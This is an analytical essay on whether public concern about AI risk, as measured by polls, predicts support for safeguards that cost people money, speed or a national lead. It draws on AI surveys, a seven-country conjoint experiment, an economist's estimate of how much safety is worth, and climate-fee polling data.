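# Why Stated Public Concern About AI Risk May Not Predict Support for Costly Safeguards

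## What concern, support and willingness to pay each measure

Opinion research on artificial intelligence (AI) covers how people feel about the technology, what they expect from it, and what they want governments and companies to do about its risks. In the United States, about eight in ten adults think it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a national poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. But the pollsters did not ask what people would give up for this, and most polls on AI omit that question too.

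Many of the measures that would make AI safer are *costly safeguards*, which lower a risk but take something from people in return, such as money, speed, convenience, jobs or a national lead. Politicians who back one often claim a *mandate*, meaning that the public has authorised the policy, including what it takes from them. Whether a poll supports that claim depends on what it measured. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), an overview from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes what people think about something from how they feel about it, and notes that neither translates directly into how they act. The vast majority of the AI survey questions in its database test beliefs and judgements. The overview listed how attitudes to AI turn into votes, and how they trade off against other issues, as open questions.

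### From worry to an accepted cost

*Concern* is how worried a person says they are about a risk, and it matters which risk. In *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports that voters in its polling who had to choose between economic disruption and loss of human control leaned toward economic disruption as the bigger worry. People who fear for their jobs and people who fear losing control of AI both count as worried about AI, but the first group may care little about a rule that makes developers test whether a system will obey its operators.

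Support for a safeguard may also depend on believing that it works. A person can fear powerful AI and still doubt that a licensing office could reduce the danger. *Mental models of the sixth mass extinction*, a 2026 study of how people understand biodiversity loss, found that perceived effectiveness was the main predictor of willingness to change one's own behaviour. However, people who thought conservation policies were effective tended to support other types of policy less, perhaps because one good remedy makes the rest seem unnecessary. These findings are correlational and may not apply to AI.

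*Unpriced support* is approval of a policy in a question that names no cost. For example, in *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on the issue, 86% of likely voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems need a guaranteed off switch. More elaborate surveys can also leave out cost. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between policy packages whose features vary at random, so that researchers can measure the effect of each feature. The packages differed in the regulation's purpose, who would write it, and whether it would apply nationally or internationally, but none of these features was a cost to the respondent.

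*Priced support* is approval of a policy in a question that states what the policy would cost and, ideally, who would bear the cost. Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping AI safety rules, even if development slows, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The question included a cost, slower development, but not who would lose by it or how much. Stating the full cost would make it possible to estimate *willingness to pay*, the most a person would give up to obtain something. Researchers measure this from people's answers or from their actual payments. The two often differ, and the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay is called *hypothetical bias*.

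A person may accept a safeguard's price and still not care enough to act. *Salience* is how high an issue ranks among people's concerns, and it can be low even when support is high. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation, but AI ranked below inflation and the economy as a priority. If the safeguard reaches a ballot, *status quo bias*, the tendency to prefer present arrangements, also reduces support for it.

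The last step is acceptance once the rule is in force, which need not match any of the earlier measures. *Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily* (Kaiser, Arnold and Otto, 2014) reports that when the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lowered the default temperature in its offices, staff tolerated 19 °C but most rebelled at 18 °C. The 19 °C setting needed no campaign to last, and a poll on whether offices should save energy would not have shown the temperature at which staff would stop accepting the change.

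### A simple model of support

A person backs a safeguard if

*E* × *V* + *S* > *C*

where *E* is the reduction in risk they expect from the safeguard, *V* is the value they put on that reduction, *S* is the satisfaction of taking a stand, and *C* is the cost they expect to bear themselves. Concern raises *V*. It does nothing to *C*, and nothing to *E* either, since being more afraid of a risk does not make a particular rule any better at reducing it.

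Suppose a woman would pay $50 a month to eliminate an AI risk, thinks a licensing law would remove a tenth of it, and values the satisfaction of backing the law at $2 a month. The law is worth $7 a month to her, so she supports it at $5 and opposes it at $10. If her concern doubles, so that she would pay $100 to eliminate the risk, the law is worth $12 to her and she accepts the $10 price. But if she also comes to think the law would remove only a hundredth of the risk, it is worth $3 to her, and she opposes it even at $5.

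In an unpriced question, *C* is zero, so she says yes in every one of these cases. She would say yes even if she thought the law useless, because *S* alone is more than zero. An unpriced majority can therefore include people who would pay a great deal, people who would pay a dollar, and people who just like being on the side of safety, and the percentage doesn't show how many there are of each.

In practice, concern can also affect *E*. Someone badly frightened may overrate any proposed remedy or despair of all of them. In the model, this is a separate effect that has to be measured, not assumed.

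Psychologists have tested a close relative of the model on everyday behaviour. They call it the Campbell paradigm, after the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued in 1963 that the obstacles people are willing to overcome reveal the strength of their attitude. In the version that Kaiser and colleagues use, the chance *p* that a person performs some act follows

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *θ* − *δ*

with *θ* for the strength of the person's attitude and *δ* for the cost of the act. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. When attitude and cost are equal, the odds are even, and a unit of extra cost takes a unit of extra attitude to make up for it.

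Kaiser and colleagues' main illustration is organ donation. About 90% of people are donors in countries that register everyone unless they object, compared with about 10% in countries where people have to sign up. The odds of being a donor are about 81 times higher under the first system, although the procedures differ only in who has to send in a card. The comparison assumes that attitudes are much the same in both sets of countries, which is a lot to assume. Still, Kaiser and colleagues sensibly conclude that neither figure on its own is a good measure of how people feel about donating their organs.

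Survey answers belong near the bottom of the same scale of effort and expense. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, use the example of a voter who marks a box on a survey to express a poor opinion of a presidential candidate. This requires very little of the voter. Fewer people give money or time to the opponent's campaign, which requires more.

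### Who supports a safeguard, and how many

Concern can predict who supports a safeguard without predicting how many people support it at a given price. People arguing about whether polls "predict" anything often treat these as the same question.

The evidence for concern is good. Much of it comes from work on the environment, where researchers can look at what people report doing as well as what they say they want. Kaiser and colleagues cite a pooled sample of 3,338 people in which environmental attitude correlated with environmental behaviour at *r* = 0.54. Leaving aside acts that nearly everyone or nearly no one performs, the strength of the link did not depend on how costly the behaviour was. Many psychologists expect attitudes to matter either less or more as costs rise, but none of the three models of this kind that the study tested fitted the data.

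Attitudes can also predict votes. Kaiser and Wilson used 44 survey items on Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale from the 1984 presidential election to work out who had voted for whom. Their predictions were right 88% of the time, compared with 58% for the best guess without the attitudes. But voting for either candidate demanded the same of the voter, so the result is about which candidate people chose and gives little indication of how many would have voted for Reagan if doing so had required a sacrifice.

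These figures may also be hard to apply to AI, because psychologists in this tradition measure an attitude with dozens of items ordered from easy to hard, while a pollster usually has one question about worry. Kaiser, Merten and Wetzel (2023), in *How do we know we are measuring environmental attitude?*, gave 787 residents of one German state 48 statements of opinion and intention and 50 questions about things they had done. Scores on the two sets correlated at 0.83 after correction for measurement error, so what people say can be a useful measure, but that result is for 48 statements rather than a single question. The group warns in its summary on the Otto-von-Guericke University site that "undemanding opinions must not be confused with behavior-relevant attitudes".

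An invented example shows how answers to the two questions can differ. Suppose 800 of 1,000 people are concerned about AI. Some of the 1,000 would support a safeguard if it were free, and fewer would support it at $10 a month.

| | 800 concerned | 200 not concerned | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support at no cost | 90% (720 people) | 50% (100 people) | 82% |
| Support at $10 a month | 45% (360 people) | 10% (20 people) | 38% |

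The odds of agreeing to the safeguard, the measure the Campbell formula uses, are nine times as high for the concerned as for the rest when it is free, and a little over seven times as high when it costs $10. A researcher who studied only this relationship would correctly report that concern strongly predicts support at either price, but would miss that the safeguard loses its majority support at $10.

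In the table, most of the people who oppose the safeguard at $10 a month are concerned about AI (440 of 620). If a campaign made all 1,000 people as concerned as the 800 who already are, support at $10 would reach only 45%. In this example, more concern would not produce a majority, but a lower price or a better reason to think that the safeguard works might.

The percentages are made up, and the result depends on how steeply support falls as the price rises. If support among the concerned had fallen from 90% to only 70%, the safeguard would have kept its majority even with no support from anyone else (560 of 1,000). The model doesn't rule this out for AI, so data are needed to determine how steeply support falls.

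### What AI safeguards can cost, and whom

The cost of AI safeguards need not come as a monthly bill. These are the main costs that safeguards can impose, along with who would bear each one first and who else may end up bearing part of it.

| Cost | Who bears it first | Who may end up with part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Slower releases | Developers, who earn later; users, who wait for better tools | Businesses that planned around the new systems |
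| Testing and licensing | Developers, with small firms hit hardest relative to their income | Their customers |
| Higher prices | Subscribers and companies that buy AI services | Customers of those companies |
| Taxes to pay for inspectors and regulators | Taxpayers, or AI companies if the state charges them a levy | Users, if companies pass the levy on |
| Delayed medical benefits | Patients who are ill during the delay | Their families and carers |
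| A lost lead over rival countries | Domestic AI companies, exporters and the armed forces | The country as a whole |

In the model, *C* is the cost people expect to bear, which may be far from what they would actually bear. Someone who assumes that the AI companies will pay for everything answers as if *C* were zero, even when the question mentions a cost.

The lost lead is a good example, because people disagree about whether there is a lead to lose. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because, he argues, China would gain from it. Yet in a June survey of Americans by Pew Research Center (2026), 18% of men and 7% of women thought the United States was more advanced than China in AI, while 31% of men and 41% of women thought China was ahead. Respondents who think China is ahead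 may not want the United States to fall further behind, but the threat of losing first place can hardly persuade them.

Some people would benefit from slower AI development. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), 71% of Americans said that AI companies were trying to encourage the technology's use for scientific and medical advances, and 78% said that they were trying to replace human workers with it. Slower releases would delay both. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. A delay that Theusch might welcome would hurt a patient waiting for a new drug. Some supporters of safeguards that slow AI down may therefore be sacrificing nothing, and their support may hold up well when the question names slower development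 as the trade-off.

Other costs reach people who never thought they had a stake. After the midterm elections of November 2026, the Nasdaq, an American stock index heavy with technology companies, fell by more than 5% as investors feared that a Democratic Congress and the states would crack down on AI and data centres. *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (Nam, 2026) reported the fall before any new law had passed. The next day Newsweek's *Poll of the day* (2026) asked readers whether they would accept a weaker economy to keep AI in check, and mentioned the threat to their investments and pensions. The question raises the cost of controlling AI but gives no figure, and that cost differs between readers with and without a retirement fund.

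## AI surveys, with and without a cost in the question

Most polls about AI ask for an opinion without mentioning a cost, and their results on the pace of the technology agree closely. When AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults in September 2026, 64% said that AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too quickly. YouGov had found almost the same in July, with 63% saying too quickly and 2% too slowly. The British figures for December 2025 were 65% and 2%, according to UK Compass' *What the UK public thinks about AI*, a report by the groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights on a survey of 2,774 adults.

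The highest figures tend to come from agree-or-disagree statements. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about three such statements. Of those surveyed, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should address it, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. No more than 8% disagreed with any one statement.

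Each of these measures would have drawbacks that the statements don't mention. The off-switch statement did not specify a mechanism, but the institute lists several that researchers have proposed, including licences for specialised AI chips, powers to cut customers off from a model, and control over data centres' electricity and network connections. Chip licences would slow developers down. Cutting customers off from a model that hospitals and banks rely on would interrupt their work. A rule against building AI smarter than humans could delay the discoveries such a system might have made, perhaps for decades. Some of the people who agreed may have considered these drawbacks and accepted them, but the poll can't distinguish them from people who simply liked the sound of an off switch.

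### How much the wording and the sample matter

Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster gives them, a habit known as acquiescence. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough estimate of the size of this effect. It analysed the answers of 1,099 American adults who in mid-2023 had rated both a statement supporting government regulation that slows AI down and a statement opposing it. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the average answer was 4.90 to the supporting statement and 3.40 to the opposing one. If people had answered consistently, the two averages would add up to 8. They add up to 8.30, so acquiescence seems to have raised each by about 0.15 of a point, which is far too little to overturn a majority of 86%.

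A bigger problem is that people can agree with a statement without weighing any tradeoff. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 77% of voters aged 18 to 34 agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI. But when the same age group had to choose between required federal review of the most capable models and voluntary review, only 50% chose required review. The two questions also differ in content, so format doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, agreeing that Congress should act is easier than choosing a specific policy.

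The type of panel also matters, but it is probably not the main weakness of these polls. On the question about pace, YouGov's online panel came within a point of AP-NORC's random sample. AP-NORC draws on a probability panel, selected at random from the population. The AI Policy Institute bought its sample through Cint Exchange, a marketplace for opt-in panels, which people join by signing up. Volunteers may differ from everyone else in ways that adjusting for age, gender, race, education and past vote doesn't correct, and some click through without reading. The institute gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks.

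Sponsorship is a more interesting concern, because the AI Policy Institute campaigns on AI safety and designed and ran its own questionnaire. It once paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions with identical wording, and the results were similar, which is reassuring about the sample but not about the wording. A sponsor can also choose which result to feature, and the cover of this survey's report shows the 86% for the off switch. The survey's eight results on federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% support. The lowest was for having the federal government test the most capable models for national security risks, which 23% opposed. That is still a clear majority in favor, but anyone estimating voters' support for a specific bill would do better to start from 59% than from 86%.

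People also mean different things by "AI". In 2025 the pollster Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split, 42% to 41%, on whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew found that 50% were concerned about AI and 10% were excited. To investigate the difference, Second Raven put the Ipsos question to 500 American adults for *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of. Among people who had considered only their own experience, typically with tools like ChatGPT, 62% said that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among those who had considered effects on society, such as lost jobs, 31% said that the benefits were greater and 39% disagreed. The same person can hold both views, but a politician may misread an answer about chatbots as an answer about the future of the economy, or the reverse.

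The answers a survey offers also matter. Gallup found in 2026 that 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. But 52% said it did equal amounts of harm and good, an answer they could not have given if the only options were more harm or more good.

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their two answers about AI's likely impact on the country correlated at 0.64, which is decent for a single question and suggests that people weren't answering at random. The share of the full sample saying that the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% in the spring and 68% in the summer, a change within the margin of error. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The general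 wish for more regulation therefore seems fairly settled, while opinion about a particular project with local costs can move quickly.

### Whether fear of AI predicts support for rules

If concern drives support for safeguards, people who see AI as risky should want more regulation. Estimates of how strong this link is vary widely.

Bullock and colleagues measured perceived risk by averaging respondents' agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm them, other Americans and future generations. Perceived risk correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing AI down and at 0.64 with support for bans, such as on AI smarter than humans. After controlling for demographics, exposure to AI, and trust in government, companies and the technology, people one standard deviation higher on perceived risk were 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for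 slowing AI and 0.59 higher on support for bans.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg report on a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries. The correlation between seeing AI as a risk and agreeing that it requires regulation was only 0.11, which means that differences in perceived risk account for about 1% of the differences in support for regulation.

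Part of the gap probably comes from measurement. The American survey used the same agree/disagree scale for risks and policies, so people inclined to agree with everything would have scored high on both. Bullock and colleagues checked for this kind of distortion and found no sign that it dominated, though they don't consider their test conclusive. They also averaged several questions for each measure, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg used single questions, which are noisier.

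I think the policies explain more of it. Hardly anyone objects to the idea that AI "requires regulation", which also appeals to enthusiasts, and the average answer was 5.28 out of 7. After Lundgren and Tallberg controlled for country and personal characteristics, people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 of a point higher on support than people who saw it as an opportunity, who in turn scored 0.21 higher than people who saw it as neither. Support is therefore lowest in the middle, and a correlation will understate that pattern because it measures a straight-line relationship. National differences complicate the picture further. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI and also gave the highest average support for regulating it, 5.59.

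People are much more divided over slowing AI down or banning parts of it, and on those questions fear separates supporters from opponents well. Most costly safeguards are closer to a slowdown than to "regulation" in the abstract, so these higher correlations are probably the better guide to who would back them. They don't show how many people would still back the safeguards after learning the cost, and the data are from 2023, when the public knew AI mainly through early chatbots.

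### Slower progress as the cost

A survey question can introduce a mild trade-off by asking people to choose between safety and something else they might value. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May, in which 80% gave priority to protecting the public interest and 19% to promoting innovation. Protection was the priority for 66% of voters under 30 and 88% of those 65 and over. However, a voter could choose protection and still assume that innovation would continue much as before, because the question did not require giving up either aim.

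Gallup's 2025 question states the tradeoff more explicitly. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults chose to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, 9% chose faster development with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% chose to maintain the rules, as did 79% of Republicans.

The wording favoured the safety option in two ways. "Maintain" presents the rules as something the country already has, so status quo bias favours them, whereas it usually works against a new safeguard. The question also combines AI safety with data security, so someone worried only about her bank details would give the same answer as someone worried about losing control of AI. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind.

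Sponsor bias is unlikely to explain this result, however. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works to keep the United States ahead in technology and has little reason to want the public to prefer going slowly. The two organisations ran another survey, of 3,152 adults, in June 2026, but the highlights in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) cover trust, training and the economy, and do not include a new figure for this choice.

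Other polls with different wording have found similar results. Axios' *Americans to business* reports a 2025 poll in which 77% thought companies should take their time over AI and avoid mistakes, even if this delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to move quickly, even if that meant making mistakes. This question was about what companies should do, so it is weaker evidence of support for laws. UK Compass cites British polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, in which 89% said safety should come before speed, even if development slowed.

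Surveys in two countries in 2025, from sponsors with different interests, all found that between 77% and 89% of people would accept slower AI development. These results are consistent enough to take seriously. Support for slowing AI does not collapse as soon as a question contains the words "even if".

However, slower development is no sacrifice for people who want it anyway, as the 64% of Americans who think AI is developing too quickly probably do. Their answers reveal little about what they would give up for a safeguard. This may also explain why Gallup's question, which included a cost, produced a bigger majority than AP-NORC's, which didn't. Estimating the effect of the cost would require asking two random halves of one sample the same question, with the cost for one half and without it for the other, rather than comparing these two polls.

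### Costs that people might notice

Falling behind China should matter more to respondents, since 79% of Americans in the Gallup survey said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might cede its lead in AI to China. Republicans were less keen on regulation than other voters, but more of them favoured stricter rules than opposed them. In the firm's March 2025 survey, a majority supported stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive, and a majority also wanted to keep America's lead.

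This is the best evidence that Americans would accept a real collective loss for AI safety. But the question describes the loss only as possible, the loss falls on the nation, and many respondents may not believe in it. Only 12% of adults in the Gallup survey thought the United States was moving ahead of other countries in AI, and 22% thought it was falling behind.

The British survey, UK Compass, comes closer to asking about things people might miss in their own lives. It gave respondents six pairs of statements, each statement making a reasonable case for one side, and asked which one in each pair was closer to their view.

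| Issue | More protective view | Less protective view |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of leading AI companies | Government should be able to investigate, audit and halt risky systems: 78% | Trust companies to manage safety: 10% |
| Reliance on American AI | It makes the UK too dependent: 69% | It keeps the UK at the cutting edge: 15% |
| Copyrighted material | Creators should give permission and receive payment: 70% | AI companies need access to keep the UK competitive: 17% |
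| Children's use of AI | Restrict it more tightly: 67% | Let children prepare for a digital world: 23% |
| National digital identity | It gives officials and companies too much power to track people: 51% | It makes services simpler to use: 35% |
| Anonymised health records | Keep them from private companies: 48% | Share them to develop treatments: 41% |

In the three pairs with the widest margins, the protective choice would burden AI companies or make the country less competitive. In the two closest pairs, accepting less protection would give ordinary people simpler services or new treatments. Protection leads by 68 points on company oversight and by 7 on health records.

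The model predicts this when more of the cost falls on the respondent, but the pairs also differ in other ways. People may trust the National Health Service with their data more than they trust AI companies, and digital identity is barely an AI safeguard. A cleaner test would vary only the cost.

There is another reason to think support for slower AI would be most fragile in medicine. Of the 13 areas of life covered in the Annenberg survey, medical research was the only one where more people expected AI to have a positive effect (57%) than a negative one (16%). The phrase "delayed breakthroughs" in the Axios poll doesn't bring to mind a cancer drug that arrives three years late, and a question that mentioned one might get a different answer.

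### What the safeguard competes with

Support for a safeguard also depends on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters chose between pairs of approaches to governing advanced AI. One was mandatory standards requiring companies to build in protections against uses such as making biological weapons and against AI evading human control. Another was no regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal they did. A third was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

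Voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to the ban by 66% to 21%. When the choice was between the ban and no regulation, they preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. Support for the ban was therefore either 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative. Both figures are accurate, so campaigners on either side could quote the one that suits them.

The institute repeated the exercise with local data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. When the choice was between banning data centres and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative was a data centre with job protections, such as retraining for workers, and safety and security requirements for its AI systems, 38% chose the same ban, with identical wording, and 47% chose the regulated data centre.

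The institute interprets results like these more as opposition to unregulated AI than as a demand for prohibition, which seems right to me. Some people who support the most drastic and costly measure would drop it if offered a less costly way to get what they want. But ballot measures on data centres rarely offer that middle option, so the 57% may be closer than the 38% to how people would vote.

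For safeguards in general, though, the finding is encouraging. The standards option beat both a ban and no regulation in direct contests, so its opponents can't win simply by changing what it is compared with. The institute says that its items named costs, including slower innovation, and paired each option with its strongest objection. But the standards option also came with a list of frightening things it would prevent, and the question didn't say how much money anyone would have to pay.

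### The seven-country experiment

A poll that offers two packages can show which one people prefer, but not which parts of it they like. Lundgren and Tallberg designed their conjoint experiment to separate the effects of the parts. They ran it in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 adults in each country.

Each person considered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, in random order. A short text introduced each setting and described both the benefits and the risks of AI there. The person then saw two proposals for regulating it side by side, chose one, and rated both from 1 to 7. Each proposal had a purpose (protecting people from AI harms, or promoting technological innovation), a type of author (government authorities or technology firms) and a level (national or international). A computer picked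 these features at random but never paired two identical proposals. Each person compared three pairs per setting, nine in all, which produced judgements of 256,302 proposals across the study.

Because the features were assigned at random, safety and innovation proposals were, on average, the same in every other respect, so any difference in how often people chose them must come from their purpose. People chose about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation proposals, a gap of roughly 12 points. The gaps for the type of author and the level were about 3 points each.

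The 12-point gap is not directly comparable with Gallup's 80% to 9%, because the scales are different. On average, both proposals had the same purpose in three of every seven pairs, and those pairs can't show a preference between safety and innovation. If everyone in the experiment had chosen safety whenever they could, the gap would have been 57 points. Based on the published figures, I calculate that participants chose safety in about 61% of the pairs that offered a choice between safety and innovation. The table gives the same calculation for each country.

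| Country | Effect of a safety purpose (points) | Approximate share choosing safety over innovation |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 69% |
| Germany | 21 | 68% |
| United States | 17 | 65% |
| South Africa | 14 | 62% |
| Brazil | 9 | 58% |
| India | 3 | 53% |
| China | 1 | 51% |

The effect in China is not statistically significant, and the one in India falls just short of significance. Both become significant without the survey weights that correct for who took part, but they remain tiny. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in countries with big AI sectors and earlier stages of economic development put more value on growth from technology. If so, what people think they would give up for safety depends partly on where they live. "Technological innovation" may mean a better job to someone in India and a new phone to someone in Germany.

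Even the American figure of 65% is well below Gallup's result, in which 90% of respondents who picked a side chose safety rules. Some of the difference must come from the experiment being harder to answer. People had to consider three features at once, and about 39% of them had failed a rather tricky attention check earlier in the survey. Careless answers pull every result towards 50%, and preferences were slightly stronger among people who had passed. But the experiment also presents innovation more fairly than the Gallup question, where choosing it meant choosing fewer rules.

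Lundgren and Tallberg found that the effect of a safety purpose also varied with social position. It was 8.5 points weaker among 1,632 people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among 6,446 people who had none of the three. Yet in the full sample, people with more education and income were more likely to agree that AI requires regulation. People can want regulation without wanting it to put safety first, and readers of a headline about support for "AI regulation" can confuse the two opinions.

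Respondents in the experiment who choose a safety proposal aren't told what innovation they would lose or whether they would ever have used it. Lundgren and Tallberg were studying what kind of regulation people want, so this is not a flaw in their study, but it limits what anyone can infer about people's willingness to make sacrifices.

The experiment could easily be adapted to measure support at different prices by giving each proposal a fourth feature, an extra $0, $10 or $20 a month on the respondent's bills. If every $10 made people 5 points less likely to choose a proposal, a safety purpose that added 12.5 points would be worth about $25 a month to the average respondent. These figures are invented, but researchers routinely calculate willingness to pay this way.

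### What economists think safety is worth

None of these surveys and experiments includes a sum that the respondent would pay. An estimate of how much spending the danger would justify can give a sense of how large that sum might have to be.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts with the figure of about $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a life when they decide on safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or around $5,000 a year if the danger from AI falls within the next two decades. Jones concludes that spending 5% of gross domestic product (GDP) every year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so 5% is about $4,250 per person, or $17,000 for a family of four.

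The condition about how well the spending works is important, and Jones puts it into a formula:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *s* is the share of income that society should spend on reducing the risk, *δ* is the size of the risk, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by their annual consumption. Effectiveness, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries cautious numbers, with a risk of 1%, an effectiveness of 0.01 and a *v* of 180. Multiplying them gives 0.018, which means spending nearly 2% of GDP, or about $1,500 per person a year.

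Jones's estimate of the best level of spending depends heavily on his assumptions. It is 15.8% of GDP under his main set and averages more than 8% across a wide range of random combinations. It can be zero if the risk is low and the spending does little to reduce it. None of these figures count the welfare of future generations, which would raise them. A later summary by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) gives his estimate as at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, roughly $900 per American.

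Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP while facing a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He acknowledges that the analogy has many limitations. People could see Covid deaths on the news, the losses came over a short period, and nobody had to vote for a yearly cost.

His estimate shows what spending would be worth to people who value their lives at the official rate, believe the risk is about 1% and expect the money to reduce it. It doesn't predict what the public would accept. Many respondents who want an off switch may doubt one of these assumptions. By the same arithmetic, an average person who thinks the risk is one in ten thousand should pay a hundredth as much to remove it.

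Even so, pollsters could base questions on Jones's figures. His lower estimate of 1% of GDP comes to about $70 a month per person, and 5% comes to about $350. In American polls, around 80% of people support safety rules even if they slow development, but these polls don't show how much of that support would remain at $70 a month, let alone $350.

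## How support for climate policy falls as the household cost rises

Researchers have spent years asking people how much they would pay now to reduce the risks of climate change, most of which lie in the future. Climate change resembles AI risk in that the harm could reach almost everyone, no household can buy protection for itself alone, and climate scientists have long been more alarmed than the public, as some AI researchers are.

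Climate surveys are a better guide to how support changes with price than to how much support AI safeguards will have. In the United States, 92% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans believe that climate change is happening, according to AP-NORC's *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (2026), whereas majorities of both parties think AI is developing too quickly. AI researchers also disagree about the danger far more than climate scientists do. A carbon tax raises the price of fuel, which nearly everyone buys, while an AI safeguard may delay something that many people want delayed.

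### Monthly fees from $1 to $100

AP-NORC and the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC) have asked Americans about a monthly climate fee since 2016. In September 2025, they asked 3,154 adults to suppose that Congress was going to impose a carbon fee that would raise their household's monthly energy costs, including car fuel, by one of six amounts, assigned at random to each person. The table uses AP-NORC's (2025) published results for that survey and three earlier ones.

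| Extra cost per month | Support, 2021 | Support, 2023 | Support, 2024 | Support, 2025 | Opposition, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 52% | 38% | 45% | 38% | 40% |
| $10 | 35% | 31% | 37% | 30% | 42% |
| $20 | 37% | 29% | 34% | 29% | 42% |
| $40 | 32% | 27% | 29% | 24% | 48% |
| $75 | 27% | 22% | 25% | 18% | 53% |
| $100 | 31% | 21% | 25% | 22% | 47% |

In 2021, a majority of respondents supported the fee at $1, but only about a third did at $10. By 2025, it had no majority even at $1. With only about 500 people at each price in 2025 and fewer than 250 in 2021, the apparent recovery in support between $75 and $100 is probably noise.

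The fee loses many supporters while its price is still low. In 2025, support fell by 8 points between $1 and $10, and by only another 8 between $10 and $100. Yet 56% of the same sample supported a tax on companies' carbon emissions, and only 17% opposed it, when the question named no household cost. People who oppose a $1 fee are unlikely to oppose it because of the cost. In the model from the first section, they expect the fee to achieve almost nothing, or they dislike it for reasons other than its price.

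Earlier surveys show a similar drop. In 2016, 57% of respondents said they would pay $1 a month and 39% would pay $10, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported. In 2018, 57% would pay $1, 28% would pay $10 and 23% would pay $40, according to The Washington Times (2019). Those questions were only about electricity bills, and the 2016 question seems to have had no neutral option, so differences in wording may explain part of the fall since 2018.

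EPIC's *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate* found that in July 2026 Americans were willing to pay an average of about $29 a month for climate policy, the lowest inflation-adjusted figure in its decade of polling. It also found that most Americans were unwilling to pay a monthly fee, so the average makes support look broader than it was.

These two findings are compatible, because a minority willing to pay a lot can pull up the average. The average equals the area under the price curve, which for 2025 is about $24 a month based on the table, without counting what anyone would pay beyond $100. The median, the amount that half the population would pay, was below $1. An economist comparing a policy's costs and benefits would use the average, but the median matters more in a vote, so a $29 fee could be worth its cost to the country and still lose badly.

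*Public willingness to pay for a US carbon tax* (Kotchen, Turk and Leiserowitz, 2017) estimated an average willingness to pay of $177 a year, or about $15 a month, which would add 14% to household energy bills. The publisher's announcement of the study, *US public backs carbon tax, and spending revenue on renewables* (Davies, 2017), reported that most Americans favoured the tax if the money went to clean energy and infrastructure. That condition may matter as much as the price, since it gives people a reason to think the tax would achieve something.

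A survey with a different method supports the low figures. Napolitan News Service (2026) found in April 2026 that 69% of 1,000 registered voters were unwilling to pay $10 a month to combat climate change. That leaves 31%, almost the same as AP-NORC's 30% at that price.

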